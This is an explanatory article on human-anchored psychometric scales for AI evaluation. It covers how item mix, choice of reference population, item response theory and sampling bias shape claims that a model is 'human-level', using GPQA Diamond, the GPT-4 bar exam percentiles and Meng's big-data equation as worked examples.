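# Human-anchored psychometric scales: comparing AI capabilities with percentiles of the human population

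## What "human-level" leaves unsaid, and what a human-anchored scale adds

A human-anchored scale scores artificial intelligence (AI) systems on test questions whose difficulty depends on how many people can answer them. The idea comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities with tests. Its supporters offer it as a replacement for the looser practice of calling an AI system "human-level", "below human" or "superhuman" after comparing its score with a human score on the same test. Such a comparison requires choosing which people take the test, which questions it contains, and which human result to use as the threshold, such as that of the average person, the average expert or the best performer on record. Reports often leave these choices out, although any of them can change the verdict.

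*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt at such a scale so far, covering 18 capabilities and areas of knowledge. It starts from the contradictions that arise when "human-level" is used loosely. By late 2024, leading language models scored around 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test spanning many academic subjects, while in a 2025 evaluation the best AI agents reached only 50–70% of human performance. These results are compatible because the tests set different tasks and the testers used different people. In much AI research, those people are a convenience sample, meaning whoever was easy to reach, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers. Wei and colleagues' 2025 review of human baselines found this weakness to be pervasive.

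### How the mix of items decides the verdict

An item is one question or task in a test, and a stated group's success rate on an item is the share of its members who get it right. Suppose an imaginary AI system solves 80% of easy items and 50% of hard ones, while people solve 95% and 20% on average. Two test-makers draw on the same stock of items, but one makes a test with 80% easy items and the other makes a test with 80% hard items.

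| | Easy items | Hard items | Test with 80% easy items | Test with 80% hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 80% | 50% | 74% | 56% |
| People | 95% | 20% | 80% | 35% |

The AI system's 74% on the easier test is 0.8 × 80 plus 0.2 × 50, and the other totals are calculated the same way. The system looks "below human" on the easier test, where it trails people by 6 points, and "superhuman" on the harder one, where it leads by 21, although only the mix of easy and hard items differs. If exactly two thirds of the items were easy, both sides would score 70%, and the system could be described as having just reached human level.

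Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, turn this arithmetic into a theorem. They treat a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, as a distribution of items along a difficulty axis from 0 to 1. The gap between two competitors' scores is then the average of their gaps at each difficulty, weighted by the share of items there. Changing the distribution can change the measured gap by at most L × W, where L is the steepest rate at which the gap changes along the axis and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, the smallest average distance that items would have to move to turn one into the other. If the gap on the intended mix of items is larger than L × W, the benchmark cannot put the two competitors in the wrong order.

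Sun and colleagues compare AI models with one another, but their algebra needs only two curves of performance against difficulty, and one can belong to a group of people. If the example's easy items are placed at 0 and its hard ones at 1, and the gap changes evenly between them, the AI system's lead runs from −15 points to +30, so L is 45 points. Turning the easier test into the harder one moves 60% of the items from 0 to 1, so W is 0.6. The theorem therefore allows the lead to change by at most 45 × 0.6 = 27 points, which is how much it changes in the example, from −6 to +21.

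Real benchmarks also have uneven spreads of difficulty. Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks from AI models' results and measured how far each was from an even spread. In ten of them, items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to be evenly spread. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, was furthest off at 0.178. An uneven spread is fine if the test-maker intends it, and Sun and colleagues defend an even spread only as a default when nobody has specified which difficulties matter. Anyone comparing AI with people should specify them, but can call a model "human-level" without doing so.

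Faulty test items are a simpler problem. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers used psychometric checks to find faulty items in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. About 8.8% of the items had ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys or grading failures; on one, "$7" was marked correct but "$7.00" was marked wrong. When those items were removed, DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second among eleven models. A human average calculated from the original items would be affected by the same errors.

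Even with sound items and a sensible mix, an average doesn't show how much people's results vary. On the hard items from the earlier example, people solve 20% on average and the AI system solves 50%. It could be that one person in five solves all of these items and everyone else solves none, so the system beats four fifths of people and loses to the rest. The same 20% average could also result from everyone solving about one hard item in five, in which case the system beats nearly everyone.

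### GPQA Diamond and its several human lines

The best-known "expert level" in recent AI evaluation comes from GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on the set. The people with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited to answer the questions scored just under 70%, according to a news report excerpted in HumanProgress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt per question.

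Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives a different expert baseline for the same 198 questions, putting expert validators at 81.2%. By that baseline, o1 was still below expert level, so the report names a later OpenAI model, o3, which scored 87.7% in late 2024, as the first to beat the experts. The two organisations therefore name different models as the first, and each is correct by its own baseline.

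The gap of more than 11 points between the two groups of experts probably comes more from how the questions were selected than from differences in talent. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) explains that the compilers kept questions that expert validators had answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts had. This filter raises the validators' average on the remaining questions. OpenAI's recruits had no such advantage, because their answers played no part in the selection. The filter also lowers the non-experts' average, which makes the gap between experts and laypeople look wider than it would on science questions in general. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a third expert figure, 65% for PhD experts, beside the current scores, along with 34% for skilled non-experts who had web access. Both numbers most likely describe the larger GPQA collection and not the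 Diamond subset.

Leading models now score above every available expert average. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers on the 198 questions. In Vals AI's September 2026 table, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the top score, 95.45%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 93.43%.

It is much less clear what kind of human achievement 96.3% represents. The expert lines are averages, so they don't show how many individual experts would reach 96%, or whether a physicist who did would come close to it in chemistry. The subject mix also affects the models' scores. o1 scored 92.8% on the physics questions and 64.7% on the chemistry questions. On a chemistry-only version, it would have scored below the recruits' overall average, though the recruits may have found chemistry harder too. OpenAI cautioned that its result did not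 make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects". None of the groups in these comparisons represents people in general, most of whom have never studied any of the three subjects past school.

A human baseline also tends to lose its use when its benchmark is retired. Vals AI stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because scores had saturated, or bunched near the top. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its overall index for the same reason and added harder tests. An expert average on the 198 old questions doesn't help interpret scores on the new ones, so a new human baseline is needed. Romero and colleagues consider this a main argument for tying the human reference to the difficulty of items rather than to the total score on a test. They ask, for example, what level of logical reasoning 30% of people can reach, and whether a given AI system reaches it. The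 answer can remain useful after the benchmark that supplied the items is retired.

In the imaginary example, the change would replace the two totals with the AI system's results grouped by human success rate. The system fails one in five of the items that nearly everyone solves, and it solves half of those that only one person in five gets right. This description is the same for both tests, and it is more informative than "below human" or "superhuman" because it includes the failures on easy items, which a prospective user would want to know about.

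### Percentiles, norms and criteria

A percentile is the percentage of a comparison group, called the reference population, that scores below a given result, so it is close to meaningless unless that population is named. OpenAI's announcement of o1 reported that on simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors and the older GPT-4o reached only the 11th. These percentiles are more informative than a comparison with the human average because they show where each model falls in the range of human scores. But the reference population here is people who enter programming contests. Most people cannot write a program at all, so GPT-4o would have ranked far higher among people in general.

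Percentiles are norm-referenced scores, meaning they compare a person's result with other people's. A criterion-referenced score describes what the test-taker did. Finishing in the top tenth of a class is norm-referenced, while passing a driving test is criterion-referenced, since the examiner does not fail the worst tenth of the day's candidates. A criterion-referenced result stays the same when other candidates improve, but results from different areas do not share a unit. Romero and colleagues give the example of short-term memory, which one could measure by how many two-digit numbers a person can hold in mind. Nobody can say whether holding seven numbers is more or less impressive than reaching level 3 on a scale of metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). Norm-referenced results all use the same unit, the share of people, so one can compare the 90th percentile in memory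 with the 90th in metacognition. However, they change whenever the reference population does, and a percentile alone does not show what a person at that level can do.

Romero and colleagues start with criterion-referenced scales, on which each level has a written description of what an item demands, and then calibrate each level by the proportion of people who succeed at its items. They compare this to horsepower. James Watt based the unit on an animal everyone knew, and engineers could then use it for things unlike a horse, such as a mill or a light bulb. METR, an AI evaluation group, follows a related principle with its time horizons, which rate tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

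### Item response theory

Psychometricians have a standard tool for separating the ability of a test-taker from the difficulty of a test. Its raw material is a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item, recording who got what right, and Truong and colleagues point out that a school examination and an AI benchmark both produce exactly this table. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that explains the entries by giving each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty. In the two-parameter logistic version, the chance of a correct answer is

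P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same axis, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The letter e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

A test-taker with ability θ = 1 has about an 82% chance of correctly answering an item with difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1.5. The exponent is −1.5, e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, and P is 1/1.22. On a harder item with b = 2 and the same discrimination, the chance drops to 18%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50% whatever the discrimination. With a discrimination of only 0.5, the same test-taker would have a 62% chance at b = 0 and 38% at b = 2, so a low-discrimination item is poor at telling strong candidates from weak ones. For their 25 benchmarks, Sun and colleagues use the simpler one-parameter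 model, which gives all items the same discrimination and leaves only θ and b to estimate.

Unlike a simple average, item response theory (IRT) accounts for the ability of the test-takers who tried each item. If half of a weak group fails one item and half of a strong group fails another, IRT rates the second item as harder. This also lets testers compare candidates who took different sets of items, provided that the sets overlap or share some test-takers.

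The formula depends on ability and difficulty only through their difference, θ − b. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. They cannot determine the unit either, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. The zero and the unit have to be set by convention, and the usual convention gives the population of test-takers an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. An item's difficulty is therefore relative to that population, so it matters a great deal whether the reference population is made up of people or machines.

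### Why a scale fitted to AI models moves

Researchers who apply IRT to AI mostly use a collection of AI models as their population, because models can answer thousands of items cheaply. Suppose the collection has three models, with abilities −1, 0 and 1, and an item has difficulty 1, equal to the strongest model's ability. A much better model then joins, with ability 4 on the same scale, which raises the average ability from 0 to 1. Resetting zero to the new average subtracts 1 from every ability and difficulty, so the item's difficulty falls from 1 to 0. The item is now rated middling instead of hard, although it hasn't changed and the three older models would answer it just as before.

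The scale's maintainers can easily repair a shift of this kind by holding certain items or models fixed and expressing everything else relative to them. Such drift is a nuisance in practice as well as in theory. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in September 2026, it re-anchored the Elo ratings of two of its tests to keep them more stable as new models arrived. Elo ratings, which come from chess, predict who will win a pairing from the difference between two numbers, much as the one-parameter model predicts a correct answer.

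A new generation of models can change what the scale measures, as well as the position of zero and the other numbers on it. The ADeLe Team, a group that overlaps with Romero's and has built a method for rating items by what they demand, makes this argument about factor analysis, a relative of IRT that looks for the few underlying abilities that best explain why some test-takers do better than others. If nearly every model in a generation has some capability, or nearly every model lacks it, that capability explains none of the differences between them, and the analysis will not find it. The ADeLe Team cites three studies of language models that found three, one and two underlying abilities respectively, and blames the disagreement on changing populations of models and narrow sets of benchmarks. It makes a similar complaint about IRT scales fitted to models, including the capabilities index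 of the research group Epoch AI.

Saturation is a further problem because once every model in the collection solves an item, IRT can't use their answers to estimate how easy it is. Much of GPQA Diamond must be approaching that state for the best models, though people's scores on the same questions would still vary widely.

It is still unclear how large the drift is. The ADeLe Team, which is arguing for a rival method, offers reasoning and conflicting results but no direct measurement. Sun and colleagues provide some evidence the other way. For most of their benchmarks, they estimated difficulties from the results of 12 models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They then left the models out one at a time and concluded that a dozen was enough for stable estimates. This supports using a dozen models available at one time, but it is a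 weaker test of what happens when a new model is stronger than all twelve, which in AI happens every few months.

Human populations change more slowly than populations of AI models. The ADeLe Team points to long-running research showing that the structure of human abilities, meaning which of them go together and which vary separately, has stayed much the same over time. Human norms do drift, and publishers of intelligence tests have had to renew theirs periodically because average scores rose through much of the twentieth century. But that rise took decades, and Romero and colleagues call a population of language models a "very volatile" reference point by comparison. If 34% of some stated group can answer an item today, roughly the same share should be able to next year, however many new AI models appear in between. However, human answers are slow and expensive to collect, and no existing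 sample comes close to representing everyone.

To build a human-anchored scale, researchers choose a reference population and find items that a sample of it has already answered. Raters then judge how much of each capability every item demands. The researchers use the sample's success rate on each item to estimate what share of all living people would answer it correctly under exam conditions, and convert that share into a level on a common scale. Romero and colleagues' pipeline covers only these steps and a test of the estimates on groups whose true results they know. Assigning a percentile to an AI system also requires evidence that people and AI systems find the same items hard.

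## Choosing the human population and sampling it

Researchers who compare AI with people have used several reference populations, from everyone alive to adults who already practise the skill being tested. They must estimate the chosen population's results from the people who took a test, who are seldom representative of that population.

### Everyone alive, educated adults and skilled adults

Romero and colleagues use the widest possible group: everyone now alive, including babies and very old people whose mental abilities have declined. The share of this group that would answer an item correctly is the item's world success rate, written p. Choosing a narrower group would require decisions about age, schooling or health, and each decision could change the result. Using everyone also keeps the group the same for every capability, so a 10% success rate in memory and a 10% success rate in chemistry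 refer to the same eight billion people.

Romero and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. India and China weigh heavily in a world average, which can hide how people in small countries and minorities perform. The population's ages and state of health also change over time. AI systems can more easily match a group that includes infants than a group of educated, healthy adults.

Including infants in the population raises a mediocre AI system's percentile much more than an excellent one's. Suppose one fifth of the population is too young or too ill to answer any item. Someone in the middle of the other four fifths outscores that fifth plus half of the rest, which puts them at the 60th percentile of everyone instead of the 50th. The effect almost vanishes at the top, where someone who beats 99% of the four fifths beats 99.2% of everyone.

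In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a narrower group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to a US high-school diploma). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can match the whole range of human mental abilities. They sample widely to cover the range of human ability, but include only adults with this level of education because they also want to predict how AI systems will do in practical situations, which require knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through formal education.

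The education rule excludes many capable adults who left school early, often for reasons unrelated to ability. It also does not specify a country. A representative sample of American adults with a diploma would differ from a worldwide one in age, language and quality of schooling, and probably in scores.

Burnell and colleagues' comparison has three stages. Testers first run the AI system on a broad suite of tasks covering ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. The tasks should be unpublished, so that the answers cannot have been in the system's training data, should range from easy to very hard for people, and should be audited by an outside party. Testers then give the same tasks to a large human sample, with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms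 on each faculty. These ten percentages make up the system's "cognitive profile".

Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in any of the ten faculties is likely to struggle with at least some practical tasks. They describe a system above the median in all ten as matching at least half of the sample, which understates its performance because few people are above the median in everything. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, so the real share is larger, but it would still be only about one in eleven if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5.

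Their highest benchmark is the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. They prefer it to the best score in the sample because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They name three main sources of uncertainty in a profile: poor tasks, tasks that measure something other than the intended faculty, and randomness in the system's answers. They do not list error in the human sample, which would affect every percentile in the profile.

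Google DeepMind had earlier ranked AI systems against a more demanding group, skilled adults, in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). In the version that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, and one at the next level the 99th. The level below "competent" has a different comparison group. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an "emerging" system as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.

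The case for using skilled adults as the reference population is clearest for specialised skills. A program that could translate one simple Korean sentence into Finnish would outperform more than 99% of the world's population, because hardly anyone knows both languages. That percentile is useless to a publisher deciding whether to hire a translator, because the publisher needs to know how the program compares with professional translators. The drawbacks are that someone has to decide who counts as skilled, and that the reference population changes with the task. The 90th percentiles in translation and chess then refer to different groups of people, so percentiles lose the shared unit that makes them attractive.

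*A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a single imagined person instead of a group. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", and scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. This is simple to communicate, but one person provides no spread of scores, so a score of 60% can't be converted into the share of people the system outperforms.

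### How far the choice moves a percentile

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if scores are normally distributed. For example, a skilled group might have the same spread of scores as the public but an average one standard deviation higher.

| Percentile in the skilled group | Percentile in the public |
|---|---|
| 16th | 50th |
| 50th | 84th |
| 90th | 98.9th |
| 99th | 99.96th |

An AI system with the skilled group's average score is at the 50th percentile of that group and the 84th of the public. A report could accurately describe it as average or as scoring higher than five people in six, depending on the comparison group. Skilled groups are often more uniform than the public, which narrows the gap between the two percentiles for high scores. If the group's scores were half as spread out, its 90th percentile would be the 95th of the public instead of the 98.9th.

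After GPT-4 was released in March 2023, researchers disagreed about which human population to compare it with. OpenAI announced that the model had scored in about the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the test that US lawyers must pass to practise. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that Eric Martinez, then a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the same result near the 68th percentile. The researchers who had run the simulated exam rejected that conclusion.

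Most of the disagreement was about which people GPT-4 was compared with, not about its answers. The 90th percentile roughly matches a chart of results from a February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they are a weak group to compare against. On a chart from a July sitting, GPT-4's score is at the 68th percentile. Some July candidates are also repeating the exam, and when Martinez compared GPT-4 only with first-time takers, his estimate fell to the 62nd percentile. Among those who passed, his estimate was just under the 50th.

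The last drop follows from the one before it. The 62nd percentile implies that roughly 30 of every 100 first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing them leaves 70, of whom GPT-4 beats 62 − 30 = 32, or about 46%. The model did much worse on the essay half of the exam, at about the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 15th of those who passed.

Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so its rank among lawyers is now only of historical interest. But more careful marking could not have settled the dispute over that rank, because the right comparison group depends on what the reader wants to know. A client deciding whether to trust the model instead of a lawyer would want it compared with people who passed, a law school might care more about first-time candidates, and probably no one would want the February figure.

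### Whether the population is only a unit

Romero and colleagues respond to critics who find their population arbitrary by arguing that most units of measurement rest on agreement. People originally chose to define the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and the Celsius scale depends on a similar choice of reference points. On their account, human data only fix the scale, and researchers can then place any group of people or any AI system on it. They suggest, for example, that PISA students, the teenagers who take a large international school test, may be above the world average in metacognition and below it in everyday knowledge.

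This is a good answer when a change of population multiplies the success rate on every item by the same factor. If a fifth of the population cannot solve any item, including them multiplies every success rate by 0.8, so an item that 50% of the others solve falls to 40%, and one that 5% solve falls to 4%. The first item is still ten times as likely to be solved as the second. Changing the population is then like converting metres into yards, and whether to include infants is a matter of convention.

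No conversion factor can turn a scale based on one population into a scale based on another if the two groups find different things hard. Imagine that 50% of 15-year-olds can solve a certain algebra problem and 30% can answer a question about household bills, while among adults the figures are 20% and 60%. The algebra problem is the easier item for the teenagers but the harder one for the adults. An AI system that solved only the algebra problem would therefore look weak on a scale based on teenagers and strong on one based on adults.

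A human-anchored scale is also harder to keep consistent than the metre. Surveyors got the size of the Earth slightly wrong, which left the metre about a fifth of a millimetre short of its definition. This did no harm, because a metal bar became the standard and everyone copied it, so every metre was short by the same amount. On a human-anchored scale, each new item requires a new estimate of how many people could solve it, and these estimates can be wrong by different amounts. The scale would then resemble a ruler with unevenly spaced marks.

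Agreeing on a unit also doesn't settle what people should conclude from "human-level", just as knowing that something is two metres long doesn't settle whether it is long enough. But readers do treat "above human level" as a judgement, and they probably have a competent adult in mind, not an average that includes infants. Romero and colleagues hope that their scales will make such phrases precise, which requires reports to state the population alongside the phrase.

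### Who takes the tests

Choosing a population takes little work compared with testing it. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines using a checklist they developed from research on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support sound comparisons between AI and people, including the frequent claims of "super-human" performance.

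Romero, Wei and colleagues summarise the recurring faults as small or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of items, and no reporting of uncertainty. A small sample alone can make a comparison unreliable. If 30 randomly chosen people answer an item that half of the population can solve, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so a model could lead the sample by 15 points through luck. If the people and the model answer different items, one can also lead simply because its items were easier.

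Reporting standards can help readers recognise a poor human sample, although they don't improve it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to publish human performance statistics and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. Developers must justify using a human figure that is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model. If they have no human baseline, they must offer another way to interpret the score, such as earlier models' results or expert judgement.

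Related work on language models has similar gaps. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed papers from 2023 to 2025 in which language researchers used people to judge machine-written text. It found that the papers often left out important details, even though the review gave credit for any information, however inadequate.

The world scale of Romero and colleagues avoids the problem of small samples for most of its sources, though not the problem of convenience. They combined five existing collections of human answers, because few others provide results for individual items together with details of the people:

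- PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science.
- TIMSS, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, tests pupils in the fourth and eighth grades.
- ICAR, the International Cognitive Ability Resource, is a free set of reasoning tests meant as an alternative to commercial intelligence tests.
- UK Biobank is a long-running health study of British adults that included a short reasoning test.
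- ReliabilityBench is a set of questions for testing language models that a group of people also answered.

| Source | People | Items used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 400,000 to 450,000 pupils in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS | National samples aged about 9–10 and 13–14, with over 360,000 pupils in 2003 alone | About 300 |
| ICAR | Nearly 97,000 people in the main sample, mean age 26, about 75% in the US | 25 |
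| UK Biobank | 168,415 test-takers from a volunteer study of people aged 40–69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK, aged 19–78 | 401 |

PISA and TIMSS have the best sampling, since both select pupils to represent a country's schools, but they cover only children in school. PISA also requires pupils to have reached at least the seventh grade, and its sample represented some 20 million teenagers, out of well over 100 million people of that age worldwide. Romero and colleagues date their PISA data to 2009 but cite the technical report for the 2006 round, so the data probably come from that round. Either way, the pupils tested at 15 are now in their thirties.

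ICAR's main sample covers 199 countries, but three quarters of the participants are in the United States. The other 198 countries account for about 24,000 people, an average of some 120 each. Most participants were students and 66% were female. Romero and colleagues add a second English-speaking group of about 145,000 people with a mean age of 25, and two small groups, one of about 240 Chinese secondary pupils and the other of 106 German university students. These additions make the collection larger but not much older or less educated.

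UK Biobank covers some of the missing ages. Its participants were 56 on average when they joined between 2006 and 2010, and the study recruited through 22 centres to reach a varied public. But they all lived in one rich country and had agreed to join a demanding medical study. ReliabilityBench supplies about half of the items in the table, but its human results come from 189 people, and it includes no individual data that would let researchers separate participants by age or education.

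The five sources test nobody under the age of nine, and only ICAR includes anyone over 78. None contains a random sample of adults from any country or from the world. The sources also use different tests. If 60% of ICAR's participants solve one item and 40% of UK Biobank's solve another, the second item may be harder or the second group may be weaker at such items, and we cannot tell which from the two figures alone. Item response theory could separate these explanations if the groups had some items in common. Without shared items, the world success rates depend on how well Romero and colleagues can correct for the differences between these samples and everyone else.

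### Why a larger sample does not cure bias

With nearly 97,000 participants, ICAR's main sample is about a hundred times the size of a typical opinion poll. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an equation that shows how little this can be worth:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that is in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the results across the population. For an item scored right or wrong, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which equals 0.5 when half the population would succeed. ρ is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and answering correctly. If people who would succeed are more likely to take the test, ρ is positive and the sample's success rate is higher than the population's. The equation follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, however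 the researchers recruited it.

For a sample of 97,000 people out of 8.2 billion, f is about 0.0000118, and √((1 − f)/f) is about 291. If ρ is 0.001 and half the world can solve the item, the error is 0.001 × 291 × 0.5, or 0.145. The sample's success rate would then be 64.5%, when the true rate is 50%. A random sample of 12 people would typically be about as accurate, since its standard error is 0.5/√12, or about 14.4 points.

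The usual margin of error does not account for this bias. With 97,000 answers, it would be about 0.3 points, so a researcher who ignored the bias would confidently report a success rate between 64.2% and 64.8%. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because more data makes researchers more confident in a wrong estimate.

A correlation (ρ) of 0.001 between taking the test and being able to solve the item is not small here, because almost nobody in the world has taken an ICAR test, and this limits how strongly taking part can correlate with anything. Even if every participant solved the item, ρ would be only 1/291, or about 0.0034. If half the population can solve the item but 64.5% of the sample does, people who can solve it were 1.8 times as likely to take the test as people who cannot. That ratio is plausible for a sample made up largely of students, mostly in the United States. The real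 imbalance may well be larger on items that depend on schooling.

Recruiting more people would reduce the random error, which was already tiny, but not the bias. As long as people who can solve the item remain 1.8 times as likely to join, the sample's success rate will be 64.5% whether it has 97,000 members or ten million.

Size does help once a sample includes nearly everyone, though no test of reasoning will ever cover that much of humanity. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) gives the example of a sample that covers 99% of a population, which has almost no error even if its selection was somewhat biased. In Meng's equation, √((1 − f)/f) is then about 0.1, so even a correlation of 0.05 shifts the success rate by only a quarter of a percentage point.

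Meng estimated the size of such biases in the 2016 US presidential election by comparing a large survey with the official results. He found a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and responding to the survey, meaning that Trump's voters were slightly less likely than others to respond. With a correlation of that size, 2.3 million responses, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

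Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election result was known. Researchers cannot tell from a sample alone how it differs from everyone outside it. All of humanity will never take the ICAR items, so nobody can calculate ρ directly for the world success rates. The next best option would be to give the same items to a small random sample. With 400 randomly selected adults, even from a single country, the standard error of each success rate would be at most 2.5 percentage points. Researchers could then see how far that country's volunteers had been from its general public. Meng likewise recommends giving small, high-quality samples far more weight than their size suggests.

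### Time, effort and outside help

Meng's equation makes no allowance for measurement error in the recorded answers. Using it on an ability test means assuming that anyone marked wrong on an item couldn't solve it. But they may have run out of time, not tried, or never reached the item, and someone with the right answer may have had help.

UK Biobank's reasoning test gave participants two minutes for 13 items, just over nine seconds each. Some people who failed an item would surely have solved it with a minute to think. If 80% of people could solve an item without a time limit but only half of them reach it in time, the recorded success rate is 40%, which makes the reasoning look much harder than it is. Romero and colleagues define the world success rate by "comparable exam conditions", but a two-minute test and a school examination are not very comparable. It is also unclear what time limit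 would be equivalent for an AI system that can write a page in two minutes.

Test scores can depend greatly on who takes the test and under what conditions. In *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rate the difficulty of programming exam problems from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with students' results. In autumn 2021, domestic and international students on one introductory course sat separate six-problem exams with many problems in common. The average difficulty rating was 2.667 for the domestic students' exam and 2.500 for the international students' exam, so the latter was, if anything, slightly easier. The mean pass rate per problem was 69.0% for the 156 domestic students and 37.7% for the 34 international students.

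The same thing happened a year earlier and a year later. In 2022, the two papers had identical average ratings, but the pass rate was 64.7% for domestic students and 30.2% for international students. The international groups were small (21 to 34 students), but a gap of more than 30 percentage points in each of three years is unlikely to be due to chance. These problems would appear fairly easy on a scale anchored to the domestic students and hard on one anchored to the international students. Across all 16 papers from the course, the average rating had almost no correlation with the average pass rate (−0.06), which Yan and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the groups of students.

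Many of the failures in 2021 were problems that students never tried. Domestic students left 19.4% of problems unattempted, and international students left 47.5%. Dividing the pass rates by the share of problems attempted gives success rates of about 86% and 72% on attempted problems, which are much closer than the pass rates. If the international students had attempted as many problems as the domestic students and kept their 72%, about two thirds of the gap in pass rates would have disappeared. That calculation favors the international students, since people tend to skip problems they expect to fail. But a blank answer could reflect a lack of programming knowledge, slow reading in a second language or poor use of exam time, and all of these count as the same failure in an ordinary success rate.

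The length of an exam also affects its success rates. In a more advanced course, one class faced 13 problems with an average rating of 2.6, and another faced six with an average of 2.3. Students with the longer exam solved more problems on average (3.3 against 2.7) but a smaller share of the exam (26% against 46%). Differences between the classes may explain part of this, but Yan and colleagues consider the number of problems itself a source of difficulty. An item's success rate therefore depends partly on what else is in the test, which complicates a scale that takes items from many tests and treats each one separately.

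Test scores don't show how hard people tried. Pupils receive no grade for PISA, and UK Biobank volunteers had little to gain from a high reasoning score. Someone who guesses wrong after two seconds and someone who thinks hard and fails both score zero on the question. AI developers, however, have a strong incentive to get the best performance from their models. Comparing the models' scores with people's may therefore exaggerate how many people a model would beat if they all tried. Researchers can reduce the problem by paying for correct answers, but this makes the results less comparable with those from older tests that didn't pay.

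Many AI systems now come with web search or a calculator built in, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the system as a whole. But if a question is meant to measure memory for historical events, a system that searches the web is being tested on search instead. Removing the tool means testing a version of the system that no customer uses. Giving people the same tool keeps the comparison fair, but the question then measures how well both people and the system search. Burnell and colleagues let the designers of each test decide whether to allow tools, as long as people get whatever tools the AI system has.

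Paid online workers are a convenient source of human answers, but they can now use AI without the researchers knowing. Suppose 30% of people can solve an item, a chatbot solves it 95% of the time, and one worker in five pastes the question into the chatbot. The recorded success rate would be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 95%, or 43%. This pulls the human baseline towards the AI result, and the distortion is greatest on items that people find hard and AI finds easy, which matter most for the comparison. Pasting may also expose an unpublished question to the company that runs the chatbot, which could compromise the item for future tests.

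The answers from PISA, TIMSS, ICAR and UK Biobank all predate ChatGPT, so respondents could not have used it to cheat. New data will need more protection against such cheating. Supervised testing would prevent most of it, but it costs far more per person than an online form and excludes anyone who cannot or will not travel to a test centre.

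## Rating what each item demands

The five collections of human answers behind the world scale cover only about 800 items. To place other items on the scale, including ones that no person has tried, researchers need to judge how hard they are. The older method is to give an item to many people and estimate its difficulty from their answers with item response theory (IRT). Researchers can also read the item and rate what it requires, which is the method Romero and colleagues use.

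### Difficulty from human answers

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, calibrated a language test on people and then scored an AI system on it, which as far as they knew nobody had done before. Each item was a pair of sentences, and the test-taker had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers drew 180 pairs from a large existing collection, in which five people had originally labelled each pair. All five had agreed on half of the selected pairs, and only four on the rest, which the researchers assumed were harder.

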